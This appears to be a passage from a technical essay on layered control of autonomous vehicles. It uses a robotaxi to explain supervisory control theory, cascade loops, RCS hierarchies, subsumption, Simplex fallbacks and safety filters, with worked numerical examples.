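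The agency levels also partly measure conversation and social skill. Yu and colleagues rate vehicles on context awareness, goal adjustment, natural language, interaction through several channels, ethical reasoning and the use of external tools. Only natural language reaches the top rating by level 3. A guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic would score badly on this scale, although it adapts its actions to their consequences better than many machines that can hold a conversation.

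One practical reason to include language is that passengers usually say what they want in words, often vaguely, and a taxi that can't interpret "somewhere quiet" can't pursue that goal. But this makes language a way of receiving goals, and a taxi might receive them by other means. Yu and colleagues similarly observe that people with limited physical control can exercise agency through eye movements or gestures. If limited movement doesn't reduce a person's agency, then limited speech doesn't seem to be a reason to count a taxi as less of an agent.

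One of their own examples, in which a taxi passenger has a heart attack on the way to the theatre, helps to separate the two abilities. A taxi that has no speech might detect her collapse with a camera, infer that the original destination no longer serves her and drive to a hospital. Another taxi might ask how she is feeling, get no answer and carry on to the theatre. The second taxi is better at conversation, but the first has changed its action because the expected consequences changed. A chart with a separate axis for conversation could record both facts.

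## How much freedom does a supervisor leave the layer below?

A taxi that must wait for confirmation before it crosses a solid line loses only one option. The scales of autonomy and agency don't measure how many options such a veto removes. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) began a mathematical theory that does. To enforce a rule, the upper layer often has to forbid more than the rule does, because events it can't prevent could otherwise lead to a violation.

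### Events that a supervisor can forbid

The theory describes a system as a sequence of events, such as a taxi entering a junction or a machine breaking down, and ignores the time between them. The plant, which here means everything below the supervisor, generates these events. The plant can include the taxi, its planner and the people around it. After each event, the supervisor can disable any controllable event that might come next. It can't prevent uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, or make any event happen. A specification defines which sequences of events the designers permit.

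A supervisor may need to keep track of past events. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gives the example of a printer that its owner should repair after the first breakdown and sell after the second. The printer is in the same broken state both times, so a supervisor that tracked only the current state couldn't determine whether to forbid the sale or the repair.

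### A crossing without a signal

Suppose a taxi is waiting at a pedestrian crossing that has no signal. The supervisor can stop the taxi from entering, but it can't stop a pedestrian from stepping out or control when either leaves. The specification is that the taxi and a pedestrian must never be on the crossing together.

The supervisor must keep the taxi off the crossing when a pedestrian is on it, and also when it is empty. A pedestrian may step out after the taxi has entered, and the taxi's entry is the last event the supervisor can prevent. The same reasoning applies after each pedestrian has crossed, so if another can always step out, the taxi can never go.

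The result would be different if there were only one pedestrian, who crossed once and went home. The supervisor could then let the taxi go after the pedestrian had crossed. But if the pedestrian stood chatting on the pavement all day, the taxi would have to wait all day.

To state the general condition, let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that the plant can generate, *K* the set that the specification permits, and Σ<sub>u</sub> the set of uncontrollable events. *K̄* contains every sequence in *K* and every beginning of one. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call *K* controllable if

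*K̄*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

In words, after any permitted sequence, every uncontrollable event that can happen next must produce another permitted sequence. The crossing fails this condition because "the taxi enters" is permitted, but "the taxi enters, a pedestrian steps out" is possible and not permitted. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can allow exactly the sequences in *K* only if *K* is controllable.

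Part of a specification may be controllable even when the whole isn't. If two sets of permitted sequences are each controllable, their union is too, because an uncontrollable event after a sequence from either set can't lead outside that set. Combining all the controllable parts of a specification therefore gives the largest controllable part. The supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive, which means it forbids no more than it must to guarantee the specification.

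A maximally permissive supervisor can still be very restrictive. At the crossing, it leaves the pedestrians completely free but never lets the taxi move. Designers can also require that some task always remain possible to complete. If that task is the taxi's trip across, the largest controllable part is empty, so no supervisor can meet the requirement.

The theory makes the supervisor so cautious because it contains no probabilities, so an event that can happen counts in full, however unlikely it is. The planner that passed the parked van, by contrast, was willing to keep its speed if the chance of hitting someone was small enough. The example also leaves out the taxi's ability to brake and the time it needs to cross. *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994) adds timing and shows that suitable versions of controllability and maximal permissiveness still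 apply. A supervisor with a clock might let the taxi go when nobody was close enough to reach the crossing before the taxi had cleared it.

### Adding a signal

Now suppose the city installs a signal that holds pedestrians back, and that they obey it. Stepping out becomes a controllable event. The maximally permissive supervisor changes as follows:

| Situation | Without the signal | With the signal |
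|---|---|---|
| Crossing empty | Forbids the taxi to enter | Lets either go |
| Pedestrian on the crossing | Forbids the taxi to enter | Forbids the taxi to enter |
| Taxi on the crossing | Never arises | Holds pedestrians back |
| Both on the crossing | Never arises | Never arises |

With the signal, the supervisor allows everything the specification permits. The taxi is freer because the supervisor has gained power over someone else, though the rule and the taxi are unchanged.

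The supervisor doesn't choose who goes first when the crossing is empty. Pedestrians could keep stepping out before the taxi enters, so the taxi might wait forever even though it often has permission to go. The supervisor could hold pedestrians back longer, but it couldn't make the taxi move. Golaszewski and Ramadge, in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, extend the theory to events that a controller can force.

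The guarantee also depends on correctly identifying which events the supervisor can control. If even one pedestrian ignores the signal, stepping into the road was never a controllable event, and a supervisor that relied on the signal can't guarantee that pedestrians and traffic stay apart.

### How early the veto has to come

Cai's example of a warehouse robot shows that a supervisor may have to block moves that come before the forbidden one. The robot must never enter an area where people work. Traffic lights control some of its moves, but it can make others at any time. There is no light between one set of shelves and that area, so the supervisor has to use an earlier light to keep the robot away from those shelves.

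In a longer version of the route, stopping the robot at that earlier light would leave it unable to complete its delivery, so the supervisor must keep it from reaching the light. But no light controls the move leading there either, so the supervisor has to forbid the robot's first step along the route. Cai's algorithm finds this by alternating between two operations. It removes the positions from which an uncontrollable move leads somewhere already ruled out, then those from which the robot can't finish its task. It stops when neither operation removes anything.

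How much freedom one party has can also depend on what another does. Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to where they started. At first, either animal may leave its room. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse use three rooms. No supervisor could allow more without risking a violation, but the animal that stays behind has no freedom until the other returns.

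### When the supervisor can't see everything

All of this assumes that the supervisor observes every event. If it doesn't, there may be no single most permissive supervisor. Suppose two taxis are waiting to use a tunnel with room for one, and the supervisor can stop either of them but has no sensor to detect when one has gone in. It can permit either taxi but not both, because one could then enter while the other was still inside. Neither option is more permissive than the other, so the designers have to choose which taxi to leave free.

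Ramadge and Wonham describe a one-way track with four sections, where two vehicles must never be in the same section at once. The supervisor can't observe one of the moves along the track. Their solution keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first vehicle has entered the last section, although the rule alone would let the second vehicle start as soon as section one was clear. They found this supervisor by searching a narrower class of solutions in which a most permissive one always exists, so it is safe but may forbid more than necessary.

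Such compromises are common because the full problem is hard to compute. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the supervision problem can be solved easily with perfect observation but is intractable in general with imperfect observation. Even with perfect observation, the number of situations to check can grow exponentially with the number of components in the plant.

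### Supervising through a simplified description

One way to reduce this burden is to give the supervisor a simpler description of the layer below. A dispatcher might represent a taxi only by events such as "takes the ring road" and "arrives", leaving out every lane change. *On the consistency of hierarchical supervision in discrete-event systems* (Zhong and Wonham, 1990) describes a manager who controls an abstract model and an operator who controls the real system. Commands pass down to the operator and information passes back up. The manager's control is only virtual, so it is useful only if the operator can produce the behaviour the manager requires. This match between the two levels is called hierarchical consistency.

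Consistency can fail even when the simplified description sounds reasonable. Suppose the dispatcher's description lists "overtake smoothly" and "overtake and hold up oncoming traffic" as separate actions, and the dispatcher permits only the first. On the road, both begin when the taxi pulls out, and another driver's behaviour then determines which one happens, so the taxi's own supervisor can only permit both or neither.

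In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) aim to make an agent follow rules while leaving it "as much autonomy as possible". They describe the agent's possible behaviour as a program and link each high-level action to a more detailed program that carries it out. They use an abstract example to show that labelling each high-level action as controllable or uncontrollable isn't always enough, because two actions may be controllable only as a pair.

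They require the descriptions to match in three ways. First, in corresponding situations, the same high-level facts must be true and the same high-level actions must be possible. Second, each completed sequence of detailed steps must correspond to only one sequence of high-level actions. Third, the supervisor must be able to enforce a choice among high-level actions exactly when it can enforce a corresponding choice among the detailed steps. This includes stopping, so the supervisor must be able to halt the agent at one level exactly when it can at the other. The overtaking example violates the third condition.

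Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, if these conditions hold, the maximally permissive supervisor for the simplified description is an exact summary of the one for the detailed description. Designers can therefore work out the high-level supervisor first and fill in the details one high-level action at a time. They get the same permitted behaviour as they would by searching every detailed sequence from the start, usually with much less computation.

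In one example, an agent has to take a priority shipment from a warehouse to a café without delay. Route C leads to a place where bad weather or roadworks may delay the agent, and the supervisor can't prevent this. The high-level supervisor therefore forbids route C and permits route A followed by route B. Routes A and C begin with the same road, so the detailed supervisor lets the agent take that road and forbids only the later turn onto route C. The agent may choose either of two roads for route B.

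Checking that two descriptions match can take a lot of work. *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control* (Leduc, Brandin and colleagues, 2005) restricts how the two levels interact, so that engineers can check each consistency condition using only one level. When the supervisor can't observe some events, *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) adds a condition under which the high-level supervisor remains maximally permissive for the real system.

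The result for agents also assumes complete information about the agent's situation, although it still holds if the same high-level supervisor is right in every situation the agent might be in. An agent that discovers a closed road halfway through its trip may need a supervisor that changes as it learns. Banihashemi's *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision* studies supervision of agents that acquire new knowledge while they run.

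### A person as supervisor

Engineers also use "supervisory control" to mean human supervisory control, in which a person sets a machine's goals, monitors its progress and intervenes when necessary, while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. An operator might send one of Sheridan and Verplank's undersea vehicles to inspect a pipe, watch its progress on a screen and take over the mechanical arm if it slipped.

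A human supervisor has much more power than Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, because she can set a target or override a command as well as forbid one. The two kinds of supervision are closest at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. A remote assistant plays this role for a single decision when a taxi needs her confirmation.

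Even then, a proof about the formal supervisor may not apply to the person. The proof assumes that the supervisor registers every observable event and can disable the next one before it happens. People look away, react slowly and approve requests without reading them. But a person may also notice a danger that nobody wrote into the specification, such as a child's ball rolling toward the road, and refuse permission.

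### What a veto leaves alone

The subordinate layer keeps every choice that the supervisor doesn't forbid, including the choice to do nothing. It also keeps choices too detailed for the supervisor's description to cover, such as which lane to use when a dispatcher permits the ring road. If the supervisor forbids all but one action, the subordinate can only take that action or wait, so a long enough list of vetoes can leave as little choice as a direct command.

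Designers can also protect some of the subordinate's choices by declaring them uncontrollable. Banihashemi and colleagues allow for this when parts of an agent's behaviour must remain autonomous. But protecting one choice can require the supervisor to restrict others. Suppose a taxi must always be free to swerve into the bus lane to avoid an obstacle, but must never be beside a bus in that lane. The supervisor may then have to keep the taxi out of the neighbouring lane whenever a bus could come along.

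A veto doesn't change how the subordinate chooses. In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, the plant operates as before, except that disabled events can't occur. If a supervisor forbids a taxi from entering a crossing, the taxi's planner can still assign the same penalty to delay and make the same predictions about pedestrians, so its goal and world model are unchanged.

Other kinds of intervention do change the lower layer's rule. Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues (2020), in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*, describe a controller that keeps a processor's power use near a target by adjusting its operating frequency. One set of multipliers doesn't work well at every frequency, so a program above the controller replaces them when the frequency moves into a different range. The lower controller then responds differently to the same error, which a veto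 could never achieve. (A safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with a safer one, changes the action but needn't change the rule that produced the original command.)

Ramadge and Wonham's theory doesn't require the subordinate to have a goal or a world model. A taxi that planned its moves and one that tossed a coin would need the same supervisor if they could generate the same sequences of events. Maximal permissiveness therefore measures how many options a layer has left, not whether the layer is an agent.

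If a supervisor restricts a subordinate's actions but leaves its goal unchanged, the subordinate can still pursue that goal in ways the restrictions don't cover. Suppose a taxi's planner gives points for dropping passengers close to their destination, and a supervisor forbids it to stop in front of a fire station. The planner may then stop across the station's side entrance if the rule doesn't mention it. Extending the rule would prevent that, but the planner would still favour the next-closest place to stop, whether or not the designers had thought about it.

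The subordinate may also change its world model in response to a veto. A taxi that learns from experience may find that its supervisor never permits a certain turn, and start planning routes that avoid it, as it would with a closed bridge. A taxi with a fixed model that doesn't include the supervisor would keep choosing the same turn and waiting for permission.

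## What can a layer still choose when another sets its target?

In cascade control, the output of an outer controller is the set point of an inner one. The inner controller receives a target and has to find the commands that reach it, whereas a veto would only remove some of its options. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, counts cascade control among the three main inventions of process control, the branch of engineering used to run chemical plants. It came into wide use there in the 1930s.

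### One loop inside another

Suppose a taxi has to stop at a line. Its outer loop measures the remaining distance and sets a target speed. Its inner loop compares that target with the speedometer reading and adjusts the throttle and brakes. The outer loop acts by changing the inner loop's target, or set point, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) describes, and has no direct connection to the pedals.

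The main benefit is that the inner loop can correct local disturbances before they much affect the outer loop's measurement. Suppose the road starts to climb at 5%, which slows the car by about 0.5 m/s every second. If the outer loop set the throttle directly, the car would be 25 cm behind after one second, and the loop could detect the hill only from that small error in distance. An inner loop that responds within a fifth of a second limits the loss of speed to less than 0.1 m/s, so the car is only 8 cm behind after one second.

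Skogestad quotes three further advantages from a 1967 textbook by Shinskey. The inner loop shortens the lag between command and effect, so the outer loop can respond faster. It lets the outer controller set a flow of material or energy exactly. It also compensates for variations in how strongly the machinery responds. In the taxi, for example, the same throttle angle has different effects in different gears, but the outer loop works only with speeds, so it doesn't need a model of the gearbox.

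MathWorks' *Designing Cascade Control System with PI Controllers* compares a cascade with a single loop on a simulated plant. The cascade's inner loop is ten times faster than its outer loop. The cascade is much better at rejecting a disturbance inside the inner loop, but the two designs follow a new set point almost identically. This is as expected, since the example tunes the single loop and the outer loop to the same speed, so it doesn't test whether a cascade could also respond faster.

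Controlguru's *The Cascade Control Architecture* points out that a cascade gives no early correction for disturbances that don't show up in the inner loop's measurement. If another car stops just before the line, the taxi has less room, but its speed still matches its target, so the inner loop won't respond unless the target changes.

### Stopping at a line

Suppose the taxi is at rest 20 m before the line, and the outer loop sets the target speed, in metres per second, to half the remaining distance in metres. The first target is 10 m/s, and the target falls to zero at the line. The inner loop has a time constant *T*, which means that it would close 63% of a fixed gap between actual and target speed in *T* seconds. If *x* is the remaining distance and *v* the speed, then

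d*v*/d*t* = (0.5*x* − *v*)/*T* and d*x*/d*t* = −*v*.

Together these give

*T* d²*x*/d*t*² + d*x*/d*t* + 0.5*x* = 0.

The car's behaviour depends on the damping ratio of this equation,

*ζ* = 1/(2√(0.5*T*)).

If *ζ* is 1 or more, the car approaches the line without passing it. If *ζ* is less than 1, the car passes the line by a fraction e<sup>−π*ζ*/√(1−*ζ*²)</sup> of its starting distance.

| *T* | Damping ratio | Distance past the line |
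|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.6 | None |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 | None |
| 1 s | 0.71 | 4%, or 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0.5 | 16%, or 3.3 m |

With *T* at 2 seconds, the target speed falls as the car approaches the line, but the car's speed lags too far behind. The car crosses the line after 4.8 seconds at about 3 m/s. The remaining distance then becomes negative, and so does the target speed. If the car can reverse, it stops 3.3 m past the line and backs up. Neither loop has malfunctioned, since the outer loop sets targets that would stop a car with a quick inner loop, and the inner loop tracks every target it receives.

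The outer loop's time constant is 2 seconds, because it sets a speed that would cover the remaining distance in 2 seconds. Skogestad shows that two simple loops of this kind avoid oscillation only if the outer time constant is at least four times the inner one, so *T*, the inner loop's time constant, can't exceed half a second here. After four time constants, the inner loop has completed 98% of a change in target, which is close enough to finished for the outer loop.

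He recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, preferably 10, because the machinery may change. If wear halves the effect of every throttle and brake command, *T* doubles. A taxi whose *T* rises from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds still stops before the line, but one whose *T* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds passes it by about 35 cm.

The outer loop could compensate for a slow inner loop by aiming short of the line. With *T* at 2 seconds, it would have to aim 2.8 m short, so that the car just reached the line before rolling back. Engineers call this margin a backoff. Skogestad's "squeeze and shift" rule is to reduce the variation first, then move the set point closer to the limit. A faster inner loop therefore lets the outer loop safely choose from more targets.

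### How much faster the inner loop must be

Engineers in other fields use similar ratios. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a usual range of 3 to 10, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives a minimum of 5. In *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026), the fan-speed loop is at least five times faster than the airflow loop. Sometimes the machine itself provides the separation. In an example from *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022), an electric motor's current changes much faster than its speed.

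Separating layers by speed makes the outermost layer slow when there are many layers. Skogestad considers four loops, each ten times slower than the one inside it. If the innermost has a time constant of 10 seconds, the outermost has one of 10,000 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. In a taxi with the same four loops, an innermost time constant of 0.1 seconds would give an outermost one of 100 seconds.

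*Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) describes a method that keeps a cascade stable without this separation, by adding a term that makes the inner loop respond to how fast its target is changing. If the taxi's inner loop adds the target's rate of change to its own acceleration, the car stops passing the line, even with *T* at 2 seconds. It comes within a metre of the line after about 9.5 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for the ordinary cascade with *T* at 0.2. The inner loop now needs more information about the outer one, so engineers lose some of the freedom to design the two separately. Skogestad suggests another option, a single controller that uses both measurements.

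### When the inner loop can't deliver

The equation for the stop line assumes that the car can produce any acceleration. With *T* at 0.2 seconds and a first target of 10 m/s, the inner loop would initially need 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration due to gravity. A car limited to 3 m/s² would accelerate at that rate until its speed matched the falling target, at about 6.5 m/s with 13 m left, and then slow down roughly as planned. The limit delays the car slightly but causes no other problem.

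A limit on braking is more serious. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 10 m/s when it is 20 m from the line, and the road is so slippery that the tyres can slow it by only 2 m/s every second. It needs 25 m to stop, so it will pass the line by at least 5 m whatever target the outer loop sets, even if the target drops to zero immediately.

The outer loop has to allow for this limit earlier. If it had set the target to 0.3 times the remaining distance, the car would have been going only 6 m/s at this point, and following the target would have required at most 1.8 m/s² of braking. Skogestad therefore makes the upper layer responsible for keeping the lower layer's physical inputs, such as valves or brakes, from reaching their limits. If an input may still reach its limit, he advises engineers to use it only for a goal they can give up, and stopping at a line usually isn't one.

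Cascades also allow each layer to use a different model. Some critics worry that these models will contradict one another, but Skogestad replies that the lower layers follow the set points they receive, so any mismatch is temporary. This is convincing only while the lower layer can reach its set point. A planner's entire model of the car may be that it reaches any target speed within half a second. That is accurate enough on a dry road but false on ice, and feedback in the inner loop cannot make it true. The inner loop's measurement may also hide the problem, because a speedometer that counts wheel turns reads zero when the wheels lock, even if the car is still sliding.

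### Which quantity the target fixes

An upper layer also has to choose which quantity to control, and that choice affects what the lower layer can adjust. Skogestad uses the example of a marathon runner who wants to finish as fast as possible. Setting her speed also sets her finishing time, and the speed may be too fast to sustain or slower than she could manage. He suggests heart rate as a better set point. A runner who holds her heart rate steady slows down on hills and speeds up on the flat without a new instruction.

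The same applies to a taxi behind another car. If the planner sets a target of 25 mph, the layer below has to hold that speed even when the car in front slows, until the planner issues a new target. If the planner instead sets a gap of two seconds, which is also a single number, the lower layer can vary the speed. This extra control doesn't require the layer to predict or compare anything, since a simple feedback rule may be enough.

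### A robot without a map

The delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control* extends the cascade to three layers. The top layer passes coordinates to the middle layer, which passes steering commands to the bottom one. The robot travels at a constant speed and can't stop, so the middle layer can only choose between left, right and straight ahead. The second edition notes that higher layers often work with discrete choices, such as which place to visit next, while lower ones work with continuous quantities such as angles.

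The robot has no map. Its middle layer stores only the target and the number of steps left, and steers by a fixed rule. In a simulation with two obstacles that the robot had no prior information about, these simple layers took it to all four stops on its list, although none of them modelled the whole problem.

The middle layer chooses every turn, but this is only action selection, because it doesn't predict where a turn will lead. A U-shaped wall could keep it turning until its 200 steps ran out. In the textbook's procedure, the top layer then moves on to the next place, even if the robot hasn't arrived. The middle layer reports whether it reached the target, but the procedure doesn't use that report to try again or change the plan.

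### A world model at every level

RCS, the Real-time Control System, gives each layer much more capacity to plan. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed it from the 1970s onward for robots, factories and vehicles. *Behavior Generation in Intelligent Systems* (Albus and Meystel, 1997) describes a hierarchy in which every node has its own world model. A node receives a task from above and generates possible plans for carrying it out. Its world model predicts the result of each plan, and another module scores the predictions for cost, risk and benefit. The node then assigns the steps of the best plan as tasks to the nodes below.

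Albus and Meystel expect the time span of plans to grow about tenfold at each higher level, while the speed of the control loops falls by the same factor. One reason they give, as with the stop line, is that nested loops tend to become unstable unless their speeds differ by about that much. They also want to limit search. With two options at each step, a plan of 100 steps has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions. If an upper level plans ten large steps and a lower level divides each into ten small ones, the two levels together compare only about 11,000 versions. However, the upper level may rule out the best detailed plan before any lower level evaluates it.

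Albus, in *4D/RCS*, a conference paper from 2002, gives these figures for an unmanned army vehicle:

| Level | What it plans | How far ahead | New output every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Commands to actuators | 0.05 s | 0.005 s |
| Primitive | Steering and velocity | 0.5 s | 0.05 s |
| Subsystem | Paths clear of obstacles | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Vehicle | Tasks involving objects of attention | About 1 minute | 5 s |

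Higher levels plan for groups of vehicles, up to 24 hours ahead. The maps also get larger and less detailed from the bottom level to the top. At 10 m/s, the subsystem level plans 50 m ahead, so it would handle the stop line, while the servo level plans only half a metre ahead.

A node can also respond to problems without waiting for its superior. If a step in its plan fails, it switches within one control cycle to an emergency step prepared in advance, while its planner looks for a replacement. The node receives its goals from its superior and can send back requests to correct them.

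The evidence for the design comes mostly from its lower levels. On the army's test vehicles, engineers had more or less finished only three levels of planning and world modelling, and had built less of the sensory processing. Albus reports that the vehicles regularly drove more than a kilometre over rough ground without human intervention. These drives are good evidence that nested models can guide a vehicle through trees and ditches, but they didn't test the higher levels, which he describes as "goal-defining".

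### A model without a choice of goal

A node in the middle of an RCS hierarchy chooses among actions by predicting their effects, but a higher node sets its task. It still counts as an agent if an agent is a system that chooses its actions for their expected effects, because that definition doesn't require a system to choose its own goal. A stricter definition might require that, but Albus and Meystel hold that the ultimate goal of any intelligent system comes from outside, from designers and operators for machines and from natural selection for animals. If they are right, the stricter definition would exclude the whole vehicle as well as its subordinate nodes, and perhaps animals too.

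That comparison goes too far when applied to people. Natural selection may explain why people have the desires they do, but a person who decides not to have children isn't pursuing the spread of her genes. Where a system's goals came from doesn't settle whether it can revise them. An RCS node can ask for a correction, but that is weaker than runtime authority over its goals. It does choose goals of a kind for other nodes, since each step it passes down becomes another node's target.

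A subordinate's choice also depends on how it weighs the effects it predicts. Two nodes with the same model and the same instruction to reach a junction within a minute may choose different streets if one gives more weight to comfort and the other to energy. An upper layer that sets those weights as well as the target has much more influence over the result. If it also had the subordinate's model and information, it could predict the subordinate's choice. The subordinate would still compare the options, but only by preferences its superior had supplied.

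Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS Version 2.0*, claim that the architecture's priorities and cost functions ensure that vehicles always obey direct orders and, when out of contact, respect the goals and rules their commanders set. The cost functions can do this only if they represent what the commanders want and the models predict the relevant effects. For example, a node with a faulty map could break a rule it had predicted it would follow.

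A model also lets a subordinate layer recognise that a target is impossible before failing to meet it. On the slippery road, a speed controller without a model brakes as hard as it can and slides past the line. A node that has estimated its tyres' grip can calculate that it needs 25 m to stop and has only 20 m left. It can't change its own goal, but it can request a new one while there is still time to steer into an empty lane. By contrast, the delivery robot's middle layer reports failure only after using up its 200 steps.

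## What happens when several controllers act in parallel?

In parallel control, several controllers act on the same plant, and a rule combines their commands or picks one. (Fei-Yue Wang also uses the term for his method of running a simulated system beside the real one.) The taxi's emergency brake is outside the cascade, so it may command braking while the speed controller commands throttle. Within the cascade, commands can't conflict because only the innermost controller works the throttle and brakes.

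### Adding, voting, selecting and ranking

Suppose three programs in a taxi each request an acceleration. The speed controller wants to reach its target and requests +2 m/s². A program that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead is satisfied and requests 0. The emergency brake has detected a pedestrian and requests −6 m/s². The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Add the requests | −4 m/s² |
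| Vote, by taking the middle request | 0 |
| Select the lowest | −6 m/s² |
| Fixed priority, emergency brake first | −6 m/s² |
| Fixed priority, speed controller first | +2 m/s² |

Adding the controllers' commands together works well when each command is a partial correction, such as extra throttle for a hill on top of the throttle for level ground. It works badly when the commands are alternative solutions to the same problem. If one program steers 20 degrees left to avoid a tree and another steers 20 degrees right, the commands cancel and the car drives straight into the tree.

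Voting suits several copies of a controller that all calculate the same thing, because the working copies can outvote a faulty one. In the example, however, the other programs outvote the only one that has detected the pedestrian. Copies also can't protect against a mistake in the software they share.

GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* explains that selecting the highest or lowest request suits a plant with one actuator and several quantities to keep within limits. If the speed and distance controllers both request a throttle setting, a low selector passes on the smaller one. The car then travels at its target speed on an empty road and more slowly behind other traffic.

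Fixed priority requires designers to rank the controllers in advance. It also requires the higher-ranking ones to issue no commands most of the time, since an emergency brake that always issued a command would always override the speed controller.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, the critic of internal models, used a form of priority in his robots. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes layers that all run at once. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching anything. The second makes it wander, and the third looks for distant places that seem reachable and steers the robot toward them. Brooks debugged each layer thoroughly, then left it unaltered and added another on top. He called this a subsumption architecture.

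Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires, and a higher layer can interfere with a lower one's messages in two ways. Suppression blocks the usual messages to a module's input for a fixed time and supplies replacements. Inhibition blocks messages from a module's output for a fixed time without replacing them.

For example, the lowest layer treats every obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, adds up the forces, and commands the robot to turn and move away if the total is large. The wandering layer combines the same total with its chosen direction, then suppresses the lower layer's command and replaces it with the resulting heading. A separate module in the lowest layer halts the robot when something is directly in front of it. The wandering layer doesn't suppress that signal, so the higher layer has priority in steering, but the lower layer can still stop the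 robot.

With only the lowest layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers, it made detours around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal. The trials lasted only a few hours, in a laboratory and a machine room, and the people moving around the robot took care to move slowly.

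An advantage of this design is that a higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. If none arrives in time, the suppression lapses and the lower layer's commands take effect again. This doesn't protect against a higher layer that keeps sending bad commands.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture addresses that problem by giving the simpler controller final authority. Lui Sha published the design in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

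Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Engineers have proved a slow program correct, but a faster one is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program under a timer, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item, and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

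A taxi can't check a steering command in this way, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's solution checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the system accepts the complex controller's command. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which both controllers receive the sensor data and calculate commands in parallel, and a decision module chooses between them.

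The decision module has to switch while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which is already unsafe because no controller could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. It also describes a common switching rule that adds a margin for what might happen before the next check.

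Suppose a taxi approaches a stationary lorry at 15 m/s, and its simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s². The taxi needs 18.75 m to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The taxi would cover another 1.5 m and then need 19.3 m to stop, so the module has to switch to the simple controller when the lorry is about 21 m away.

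If the simple controller could brake at only 3 m/s², the system would have to switch to it at about 40 m. A weaker backup therefore restricts the complex controller more, even on trips when the backup never takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its computers have what he calls triple-triple redundancy against hardware faults, but the aircraft also has two different flight controllers, a sophisticated new one for normal use and a secondary one. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

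The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable. All these guarantees depend on an accurate estimate of what the simple controller can do, and worn brakes or ice could make that estimate wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor that can also trigger the switch, so the design can handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

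### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command even if a small correction would have been enough, while a safety filter makes only the correction. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) defines a safety filter as a rule that takes the requested command and produces the closest command, measured by squared difference, that keeps the system safe.

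Suppose a taxi follows another car, which is travelling at 10 m/s. The gap is 25 m and must never fall below 5 m, so the taxi has 20 m to spare. The filter allows that spare distance to shrink by at most a quarter of its current value per second, a rate of 0.25 per second. The gap may therefore close at up to 0.25 × 20 = 5 m/s, and the permitted speed is

10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15 m/s.

If the planner requests 20 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 15 m/s, but it passes a request for 12 m/s unchanged. The more general filters in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) also leave a command unchanged if it already meets the constraints.

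The limit falls as the gap closes. A taxi that keeps requesting 12 m/s gains 2 m on the other car every second, so after six seconds the gap is 13 m and the limit is 12 m/s. From then on, the filter slows the taxi gradually toward 10 m/s, and the gap approaches 5 m without reaching it.

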